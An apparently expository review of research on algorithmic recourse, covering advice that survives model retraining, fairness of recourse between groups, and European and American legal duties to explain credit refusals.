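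The new model gives an accepted profile the same score as before if knowing whether someone reached that profile by following advice would not help predict their outcome. If there are no hidden common causes, this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may change an effect of the outcome, as when people use software to generate GitHub commits. Less obviously, the decision or the advice may depend on an effect of the outcome, even though people change only the outcome's causes.

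In their example of the less obvious failure, an employer looks at whether people have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified, so the employer accepts them. Among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are active, so the employer refuses the rest and advises them to get a degree. But their inactivity was a sign of low *autonomy*, an unrecorded trait that affects qualification, so only 18% of them will be qualified after getting a degree.

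They now have the same recorded profile as everyone else with a degree. If they make up a fifth of the people with that profile, the qualified share falls to 47.6% (the paper's appendix gives 48.4%, which doesn't match its own sum). That is below the 50% threshold, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never received advice. By the same calculation, about 14% would be enough to bring the qualified share below the threshold.

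The group version of ICR could give this harmful advice, since it puts the chance of being qualified after a degree at 55%. The individual version would take the missing GitHub activity into account and put the chance at 18%, so it would not recommend the degree for any reasonable target.

König and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes advice valid as long as people act only on causes:

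- The background variables behind the outcome and its effects take new values after the advice. In the degree example, autonomy stayed the same.
- The background variables stay the same, but the features reveal the same information about them before and after the action. This holds when every equation is linear and adds its noise at the end, and for some equations that multiply by the noise.

Neither condition guarantees that advice to change an effect of the predicted outcome will still work after retraining. The paper's example is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who applies to spend a day outside. Staff add a general safety score to the score from a short examination that day, and approve the request if the total is at least zero. Refused patients learn to give better answers in the examination, raising their total to exactly zero. After retraining, the examination counts for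 less, and all of these patients with a general score below zero are refused again. Under the paper's equations, they make up about 80% of the patients who were originally refused.

The experiments used five simulated populations and one real dataset on first-year college grades, with an assumed causal graph. Each included one cause and one effect of the outcome. A third of the records used for retraining came from people who had followed advice. The table shows how many percentage points the acceptance rate fell when the retrained model replaced the old one.

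| Relations between variables | Nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse, individual | Causal recourse, group | ICR, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | 94 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | 88 | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 79 | 0 |

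ICR kept its acceptance rate even in the three simulated populations where neither condition held. The other methods did badly everywhere except in the fourth row, although the paper says they fail severely across all settings. König and colleagues set the costs so that changing the effect was always the more attractive option. The results therefore show how much damage gaming can do when it is easy, but not how often real advice would involve it.

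Causal recourse did no better than nearest counterfactual explanations here. The results depended on whether the advice was to change a cause of the outcome, and a causal graph of the features alone doesn't show which features cause the outcome.

### Recourse and retraining as a loop

A lender could also change the model instead of the advice, so that gaming is less rewarding. This usually makes the model less accurate, because features that people can game are often good predictors, so König and colleagues prefer to leave the model alone. Avasarala and colleagues instead take the advice into account when choosing the model. In their framework, the lender publishes a model, people follow the advice it generates, and the lender retrains on the results. They look for a *stable* solution, a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

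An invented example with one feature shows how this works. Suppose the feature has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the lender multiplies it by a weight w to predict repayment. The original data give a weight of 1. The advice asks everyone to raise the feature by A × w, so people change it more when the lender relies on it more. If the change is pure gaming, retraining by least squares gives

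new w = 1 / (1 + A²w²)

With A = 1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. With A = 3, it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. If the change improves repayment by as much as it raises the feature, the weight stays at 1 in both cases.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable solution if the strength of people's responses, κ, is low enough. The limit on κ is stricter when actions take little effort or have large side effects. For the two datasets in their tests, the proof covers only values of κ below about 10⁻⁸, at which people would hardly change anything. The proof allows for the worst case anywhere in the data, so retraining may still reach a stable solution when responses are stronger.

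The simulations converged far beyond that limit. They used simulated loan applicants from earlier work on causal recourse and data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the Taiwan data, full retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. On the loan data, it settled at lower strengths but failed to settle at κ = 5, 10 and 15. Adjusting the model in small steps made steady progress on both datasets, though in some settings it was slow to meet the stopping rule. The stable models were close to the best models that a random search found.

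The stable model was more accurate than a naive model that ignores the feedback, and its advantage grew as responses became stronger. Both models used the same causal graph, so this shows the value of anticipating feedback. Avasarala and colleagues say their analysis shows an advantage of causal over non-causal recourse, but none of their experiments, including those in the appendices, compares the two. One appendix describes an "improvement-constrained" action, but "improvement" there means a higher predicted score.

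The setup also limits what the tests can show about gaming. Avasarala and colleagues estimated each feature's effect on the outcome by regression, so a feature that merely predicts repayment can count as one that improves it. In the Taiwan test, the easiest feature to change was the credit limit, which the bank sets. In the printed formula for the simulated loan score, higher income and savings lower the score, presumably because of a sign error.

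A deeper problem is that the framework gives everyone the same advice, including people with high scores. If everyone raises a feature by the same amount, an ordinary regression can account for the shift by changing its constant term, without changing the weights. Neither the paper's model nor the example above has a constant term. If the example had one, its weight would stay at 1 even under pure gaming, and retraining would settle after one round. In reality, the people who act on advice are mostly those who were refused, and they act in different ways, so the weights would change, as they did in the experiments by König and colleagues.

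### People the model has wronged

The case for improvement assumes that the refusal was reasonable, but some refused applicants would have repaid and have nothing to improve. In the hospital example, 35% of vaccinated visitors with symptoms are free of Covid. One of them might have a cough from an allergy. With a target of 90%, the individual version of ICR produces no recommendation for this visitor, who is already vaccinated. Taking cough drops would get the visitor admitted, which would be the correct decision.

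The objection is stronger when the model relies on something it shouldn't. König and colleagues describe a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid, perhaps because people from that country tend to have received a different vaccine. It would be unfair to require this person to lower their risk before attending. König and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

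Their main answer is to separate recourse from contesting a decision. A nearest counterfactual explanation can help someone challenge a refusal, while someone who accepts the refusal needs advice that will keep working. In 2021, König and colleagues suggested that lenders offer both kinds of explanation but guarantee only advice that leads to improvement. Guaranteeing advice that merely games the model would commit the lender to decisions it knows are wrong.

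This division is reasonable when people have a real chance of winning a challenge. An applicant refused by mistake should get the loan without having to open dummy accounts. But a challenge can be slow or fail, and the applicant may need the loan in the meantime. Gaming then harms the lender very little, since this applicant would repay, though the lender can't tell such applicants from others who open dummy accounts.

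What counts as improvement also depends on who defines the outcome. Repayment is fairly clear, but König and colleagues admit that the target is vague in hiring. If "qualified" means that past managers rated someone highly, and those managers favoured people like themselves, ICR will recommend ways for applicants to satisfy that preference and count them as improvement.

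## Whether recourse is fair between groups

A model can predict equally well for two groups even though one group must do much more to reverse a refusal. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about credit cards. In an illustrative version with dollar figures, incomes average $50,000 in both groups, and the lender approves anyone above that figure. The standard deviation is $10,000 in the first group and $20,000 in the second, so refused applicants in the second group typically need a larger increase in income to be approved.

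Suppose income alone determines who deserves a card. The model then makes no mistakes and approves half of each group, so it passes the usual tests of fair prediction. But refused people are on average about $8,000 short in the first group and about $16,000 short in the second.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) proposed a direct measure of this kind of unfairness in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*. They define a person's recourse as the distance from their features to the nearest point the model would accept. A group's recourse is the average distance among its refused members, and the unfairness is the difference between the two groups' averages.

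Gupta and colleagues reduce the difference in recourse between groups by penalizing unequal distances to the decision boundary when they train the model. They change the model rather than the advice because, if a lender made the advice equally demanding by giving one group harder tasks than necessary, people in that group could ignore it and take the easier route. Moving the boundary changes who is refused, so Gupta and colleagues recalculate the distances and retrain until the decisions stop changing. They reject the complaint that this lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, which they say depends on the original standard having been right.

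On four public datasets, the linear version reduced the difference in average distance between groups by 52% to 90% in the training data but by 0% to 29% among new people. A more flexible version reduced it by 23% to 55% among new people. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The result was worst on the German credit data, where an 80% reduction in training disappeared in the test set of 200 people. With so few refused men and women to average over, equal distances in the training data are weak evidence of equal distances among new people.

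### Equal distance, unequal effort

Distance to the boundary doesn't account for the side effects of a change. Suppose the lender in the loan example gets applications from two groups, and everyone has the original applicant's salary of $75,000 and balance of $25,000. People in the first group save 30% of any extra salary, as the original applicant does, while people in the second save 10%, perhaps because they support more relatives. The costs below are calculated by dividing each deliberate change by the range used earlier, which is $120,000 for salaries and $40,000 for balances.

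| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest acceptable profile | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Raise needed | $10,000 (0.083) | $16,667 (0.139) |
| Extra saving needed | $5,000 (0.125) | $5,000 (0.125) |
| Cost of the minimal intervention | 0.083 | 0.125 |

The measure by Gupta and colleagues finds no unfairness here, yet the second group's easiest option costs 50% more.

Distances can also differ between groups when effort is equal. If applicants in the first group were $37,500 short instead of $25,000, they would need a $15,000 raise, an effort of 0.125. Both groups would then face equal effort, but the first group's distance would be 0.188. A lender that equalised the distances would make the effort unequal. To detect this, the lender would need to know each group's savings rate, which is harder to learn than a single rate for everyone.

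### Two definitions of fair causal recourse

Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace distance with the cost of the minimal intervention. Recourse is fair at the *group* level if the average cost is the same for the refused members of every group.

Their *individual* definition compares each person with a *counterfactual twin*, the person they would have been in another group. Pearl's three steps produce the twin, and the action step changes the protected trait. Recourse is fair if each person has the same cost as their twin. Unfairness is the largest difference in cost between any person and their twin.

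Recourse that is fair between groups can still be unfair to individuals. The proof uses a model with a single feature, either 0 or 1, that accepts people who have a 1. The feature equals the result of a coin toss in one group and the opposite of the result in the other. Half of each group is refused, and every refused person is the same distance from acceptance, so the average distance is the same in both groups. But every refused person would have been accepted if they had belonged to the other group and had the same coin toss.

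Fair prediction also does not guarantee fair recourse. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. In the credit card example, moving someone from the first group to the second doubles their income's distance from the average, so a person earning $40,000 in the first group would earn $30,000 in the second. The lender would refuse them in either group, so the decision is counterfactually fair, but they would need $10,000 more income for approval in the first group and $20,000 more in the second.

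This proof depends on the decision being yes or no. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a model that gives a probability of approval would usually score the two people differently, and so would not be counterfactually fair. Many lenders calculate such scores, so an auditor who examined the scores as well as the decisions could detect this problem.

They also prove that individual fairness is achievable if the model uses only features that the protected trait doesn't affect, because the model then receives the same inputs for the person and the twin. The guarantee also requires that both have the same options and that each option is equally difficult for both, which fails if, for example, one group is discouraged from taking certain jobs. Traits such as age and gender affect so many features that leaving out all the affected ones can make the model much less accurate. The alternative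 is to replace each affected feature with its background variable, which is assumed to be independent of the trait.

### The experiments

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people who each had three features and belonged to one of two groups. The table gives results for support vector machines, the type of classifier that Gupta and colleagues modified, when the features affected one another linearly. Smaller gaps mean fairer recourse.

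| Training | Accuracy | Gap in distance | Gap in cost | Largest individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and the protected trait | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| All features without the trait | 89.4% | 1.61 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Equalised distance | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features the trait doesn't affect | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Those features plus background variables | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

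Hiding the trait from the model did not help. Equalising distance narrowed all three gaps but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, a far larger drop than Gupta and colleagues found on real data. The proof guarantees the zeros in the last column.

The results in the last row, which look the best overall, don't fit the equations in the paper's appendix. In those equations, the correct labels depend partly on group membership, while the background variables are independent of it, so a model using only those variables could be right at most about 80% of the time. The reported 89.6% suggests that the "background variables" in the experiment carried information about the group, which would also explain the large gap in cost. A lender would have to estimate these variables, and von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that this relies on untestable assumptions.

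They also examined the Adult dataset, census records used to predict high incomes, with a model that didn't use sex, age or nationality. They took ten refused people from each of the eight groups that these traits define. The average cost of recourse differed by up to 33.3 between groups, and the largest difference between a person and a twin was 61.5. That person was a married woman aged 38 or over who was not a US national and worked 25 hours a week without pay. She was advised to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. Her male American twin in the same age group was advised to get a professional degree and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5.

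The kinds of advice differ strikingly, but the effort scores mean little because they depend on how each change is measured. Her score is 92 minus 25, since each extra weekly hour counts as 1. Education is measured in levels, so a professional degree is treated as about as hard as working six more hours a week. On a more sensible scale, the man might well have had the harder task.

### Subsidies instead of a new model

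In the credit card example, no single income threshold gives the two groups equal recourse unless the lender approves everyone or no one. A separate threshold for the second group could equalize recourse, but by the same figures it would have to be about $36,000 lower, and the lender would then refuse only 4% of that group instead of half. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the problem stems from the difference between the populations, and that changing the model puts the burden of fixing it on the lender.

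The paper proposes a *societal intervention*, a change to the conditions that produce people's features. In its example, the state pays a subsidy to members of the second group whose incomes are far below the threshold. In the dollar figures above, everyone in that group who is more than $15,000 short receives $15,000. Nobody crosses the threshold, so the lender's decisions stay the same, but the average refused person in the group is about $9,200 short instead of $16,000. This closes about 85% of the gap between the groups, at a cost of roughly $3,400 per member of the second group. The paper describes the remaining effort as equal, although a gap of about $1,200 is left.

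The proposed subsidy acts on the cause of the gap in recourse, which neither individual advice nor a new model can do. But narrowing that gap is an odd goal for public spending. Every recipient must still earn the rest of the required income to get a credit card, while the same budget could lift some people over the threshold. The stronger argument for the subsidy is that it goes to the people with the lowest incomes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues present it as a toy example and say that such policies need much more study.

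### Would another group have made it easier?

The individual definition is appealing because a person treated unfairly gains nothing when other members of the group are treated well. But it measures more than the effort of acting. In the savings example, the applicant from the second group has a bank balance $17,500 above 10% of salary. The twin in the first group keeps that $17,500 and saves 30% of salary, so the twin has a balance of $40,000 and is approved immediately. The twin's cost is therefore zero, while real applicants in the first group face a cost of 0.083.

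For the applicant from the first group, the twin has $10,000 in the bank and would have to save another $20,000, at a cost of 0.5. The two applicants have identical files and their actual costs differ by 0.042, but under the definition the unfairness is 0.125 for one and 0.417 for the other. This is because the definition counts the whole effect of group membership on a person's finances up to the day of the application.

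Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, object that when the twin would already have been accepted, the definition gives maximal unfairness and no information about effort. They instead compare the average cost of recourse for real people with similar features in each group, and the share who have any recourse. In the savings example, this gives the right comparison, 0.083 against 0.125. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also matches similar people across groups, without needing a causal graph. But matching takes people's features as given, so if employers underpay one group, comparing people on the same salary hides the underpayment.

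A deeper objection is that a counterfactual twin, the same person with a different race, may not be possible. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2018) that race is not a trait one could switch while leaving the rest of a person intact. On her account, being black in America is partly a matter of social position, including how institutions and other people treat someone. If that position and treatment are part of what race is, they are not separate effects of it, and a causal graph with arrows from race to each of them misdescribes the relationship.

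In the Adult example, the woman who works unpaid in sales has a counterfactual twin who is a paid cleaner with some college education. The model changed her job, schooling and hours along with her sex and nationality, and kept only unrecorded factors, so it is hard to say in what sense the two are the same person.

Researchers still draw causal diagrams that include protected traits. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) has one in which race affects a person's criminal record and reoffending score, while birthplace affects both race and the score. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) changes a complainant's protected trait in a causal model to find people to compare with the complainant.

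One reply, from the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is to study *perceived* race. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. This works well for detecting bias in a loan officer but helps little with recourse, where race may not be an input to the model and the groups differ because of what happened long before the application.

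Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered a more useful reply in 2016. They treat race as a bundle of components, some of which can change, such as neighbourhood or income. In the savings example, if the applicant from the second group could save 30% of a raise from now on, as people in the first group do, the effort they need would fall from 0.125 to 0.083. This comparison doesn't require imagining the applicant as a member of another race, and it points to something a government could act on, such as the cost of caring for relatives. Kohler-Hausmann's objection would still apply to anyone who added up such components and called the total the effect of race.

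The objection mostly doesn't apply to the group definition, because that definition compares groups as they are and uses the causal model only to predict the effects of actions such as earning more. This defence doesn't cover the individual definition or the guarantee based on features that the trait "doesn't affect".

### Who is refused in the first place

Both definitions can miss a more basic inequality. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2026), Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues describe a lender that refuses 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another of the same size. If the average effort needed to reverse a refusal is the same in both groups, the usual measures show no unfairness, although ten times as many people in the second group have to make that effort. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore multiply each group's average effort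 by the share of its members the lender refuses.

They also propose looking at *social burden*, which counts only people who were qualified and should never have been refused:

average cost for qualified people who are refused × share of qualified people who are refused

The training method MISOB gives more weight to qualified people who would face a high burden, without using anyone's race or gender. On the Adult data, with recourse generated by Wachter and colleagues' method, it reduced the burden on the worst-off racial group from 1.28 to 0.79, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81% to 82%. The gap between groups grew from 0.01 to 0.16, but only because some groups gained more than others. Gaps alone are therefore a poor way to judge a model, since a lender can close a gap by making things worse for everybody.

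Social burden can also miss differences in recourse between groups. In the credit card example, the model makes no mistakes, so the burden is zero in both groups, even though one has twice as far to go. These tests measure burden as a distance, so they also ignore side effects.

Recourse can differ between groups in ways other than cost. In *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026), women had worse recourse than men across 4,142 solutions, and cost accounted for only about a quarter of the difference. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) train a system to produce a short list of actions that works for similar shares of both groups and gives each group the same number of effective options. They use no causal model, so they may misjudge which actions are effective. In the savings example, a $10,000 raise would count as useless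 to both groups, though it is enough for the first group and leaves the second group $10,000 short.

Designing advice to keep working after the model changes can widen these gaps. Ganesh and colleagues found that in most of their tests, as more of the advice still worked after retraining, the groups differed more in the effort required multiplied by the refusal rate. Their alternative, in which the lender chooses among equally good new models, did not widen the gap, because applicants didn't have to do anything extra.

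## What the law requires of a refusal

A lender that refuses a loan has legal duties to the applicant whether or not it offers recourse. European and American rules all require some kind of explanation, and European data protection law also gives the applicant a right to contest the decision, but none of these rules requires the lender to advise the applicant on how to get a different one.

### Explaining and contesting under European law

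The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

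Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The ruling settled the dispute that Wachter and colleagues had joined.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had rated her not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave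 CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the result.

The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, but that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

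### How close this comes to a nearest counterfactual

That statement closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. But the Court only allowed national judges to accept such statements, and it did not require the *nearest* alternative. The lender could truthfully say that a salary of $400,000 would have been enough, even though this would not help the applicant.

A single counterfactual may also give the applicant too little information. If it changes only the balance, the applicant won't learn from it that the lender also used their salary. The lender would be safer giving two counterfactuals, one with a balance of $30,000 and one with a salary of $100,000. It could also state its rule, which is simple enough for anyone to understand.

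The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. An explanation that serves this purpose can differ from one that serves as advice. The expert's list of the data behind CK's score included her date of birth, address and sex. Recourse methods leave features such as sex out of the search because telling people to change them would not be useful advice. But if a man would have got the contract, that could be the most important fact for someone contesting the decision, and a company that explained its decisions only through actionable changes would hide it.

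The judgment would not oblige the lender to reveal that savings depend on salary. The right covers the procedure that the lender applied, and the lender's rule contains no equation for savings. The lender can therefore truthfully and lawfully tell the applicant that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough, even though a smaller raise would do.

A lender that uses causal recourse bases its advice on a background variable estimated for the applicant and a forecast of their balance. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation, and the Court treats data that a company generates about a person as personal data, so the applicant could probably ask to see these figures. The applicant would therefore have a legal route to the savings equation only if the lender had already built a causal model.

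### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

These GDPR rights cover only decisions made solely by automated means. If a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may apply instead. As reproduced in *EU AI Act*, it gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is high-risk and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision or to receive advice.

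The start date of the right is less clear, but on a plain reading Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has no entries between Article 77 and Article 95, so the wording of Article 86 is unchanged. The Act's general start date also remains 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

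A lender could dispute this because Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. If no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, Article 86 would not apply to any of them before then.

The plain reading still seems better, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The reasons for the delay also support it. The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, and a bank doesn't need a technical standard to explain a refusal. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 exempted most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so an older credit model might fall outside Article 86 on either reading.

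The Act separately requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists this duty as subject to a grace period. For now, applicants may have a right to an explanation of a system even though the Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell them it was used.

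### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

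The lender's duty is modest under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

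To choose the reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In the loan example, each dollar of salary is worth one point and each dollar in the bank is worth five. The averages below are invented.

| Comparison group | Average salary | Average balance | Shortfall on salary | Shortfall on balance | Main reason |
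|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | $90,000 | $27,000 | 15,000 points | 10,000 points | salary |
| All applicants | $72,000 | $30,000 | none | 25,000 points | balance |

Two lenders with the same rule and the same applicants could therefore give this person different main reasons. Neither calculation is designed to find the smallest change that would secure the loan. An applicant whose letter lists salary first might spend a year looking for a better-paid job, although another $5,000 in the bank would have been enough.

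Regulation B comes closest to advising applicants in its rules on incomplete applications. The lender can send a notice listing the missing information and a deadline for supplying it, so the applicant knows exactly what to do, but this covers only paperwork. A lender can also make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, though it doesn't have to keep the offer open for any particular time. The notice rules give applicants no right to contest a refusal or have a person review it. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets them dispute errors in their credit reports.

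### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In 2023 it added that ticking a reason on its sample form was enough only if that reason was specific and a principal reason for the refusal (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023). DSNews reported at the time that explaining reasons helps people improve their chances of future credit, which is also the aim of recourse.

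The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its notice. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

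*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, July 2026) reports that the CFPB issued a similar document, Circular 2026-03, in May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, since the agency doesn't appear to have announced a new circular.

The duty to give reasons survives the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The commentary still requires a lender to disclose the actual reasons, even when the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. A lender whose model is too complex to yield accurate reasons would still break the rule, though it has less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce it.

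Another change matters more for fairness between groups. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", under which a lender's practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. The rule does not change the duty to give reasons, but it makes Regulation B harder to use against a lender whose model unintentionally makes recourse more difficult for one group.

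### What the refused applicant would learn

The table shows what the lender in the example might write to meet each duty.

| Rule | What it requires | What the lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | an explanation, on request | We used your salary and bank balance. A balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000 would have been enough. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | a chance to contest | You can give us your views and ask a member of staff to review the decision. |
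| AI Act, Article 86 | an explanation, on request | A scoring system advised our loan officer to refuse, because of your salary and bank balance. |
| Regulation B | the principal reasons | Salary; bank balance. |

None of these letters would show that savings depend on salary. Only the first gives the applicant a target, and its salary figure is $15,000 higher than they need.

### Who answers for advice that fails

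These rules don't require lenders to give advice, so they set no standard for it and don't specifically forbid basing it on an unproven causal model. If the advice failed, the applicant would have to rely on general law about promises, misleading statements and unfair treatment of consumers. The GDPR gives a right to compensation for breaches of the regulation, but a wrong forecast is probably not a breach in itself.

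Much would depend on how the lender words the refusal. Suppose it writes "get a $10,000 raise and we will approve the loan" to the heir who saves only 10% of salary. The heir gets the raise but saves too little of it, and the lender refuses again. That letter reads like a promise, so the heir could reasonably expect the lender to honour it.

The heir would have a weaker complaint if the lender had written that it would approve an applicant with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000, and that a raise might be enough because people on this salary usually save about 30% of it. The first statement describes the lender's own rule, which the lender controls and can check, so the lender should be responsible for it. The second is a prediction about the heir's finances, and it depends partly on habits that the heir knows better than the lender does. The lender should be responsible for the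 prediction if it hid the assumption about saving or had good reason to doubt it, for instance because earlier applicants had followed the same advice and failed.

Demanding proof of the causal model first would be too strict. Data generally can't provide that proof, so the standard would rule out nearly all advice with side effects, including advice that would help most recipients. Lenders could instead state their assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens to people who reapply.

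Lenders currently have little legal reason to offer causal advice. A counterfactual about the lender's own rule helps it meet a duty in Europe and carries little risk as long as it is true. Causal advice meets no duty and exposes the lender to complaints, so a cautious legal department would probably remove it from the refusal letter, even when it would save the applicant from seeking a much larger raise than they need.

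### Contesting instead of complying

Critics of recourse object that it makes the person who was refused cope with a faulty system. CK's case supports them. If her credit standing really was very good, advice to save more or move to another address would have made her responsible for fixing someone else's error. She needed to know why the result she was shown differed from the one used to refuse her the contract, and the Court of Justice held that the company must explain any such difference.

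When someone contests a decision, the institution has to do the work, and the person needs neither a causal model nor a year of saving. But the challenge may fail, and it can take far longer than saving would. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had failed to give CK enough information, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling rejected her request. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court's finding, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

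The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Applicants can therefore ask the authority or court to check a counterfactual that they can't test themselves, though few people will do this over a phone contract.

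The objection is weaker when the refusal is correct. An applicant who couldn't afford the repayments gains nothing from a successful appeal, and good advice might help. Where the problem is low pay, the remedy may have to come from public policy rather than from the lender or the applicant. To avoid shifting the burden unfairly, a lender could begin its letter by explaining what data it used and how to contest the decision, before giving any advice. Applicants who were wrongly refused would then be less likely to spend months trying to satisfy a mistaken decision.

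### Recourse in practice

No lender or public agency appears to have published an account of using either method to advise the people it refuses. Some may use them without saying so, but the documented practices are simpler. The CFPB's commentary describes lenders that review a person's finances before any formal application and tell them how much they could borrow, at what rate and under which programmes. It also refers to a sample letter that combines a refusal with a counteroffer. Both practices adjust the loan to the applicant's current circumstances, which may suit someone who needs a car this month better than advice on how to qualify next year.

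American credit-score websites such as myFICO offer simulators that show how paying off a card or missing a payment might change a person's score. These come closer to recourse, because people can try out an action before taking it. But the simulators estimate a score, not a particular lender's decision, and users have to come up with the actions themselves.
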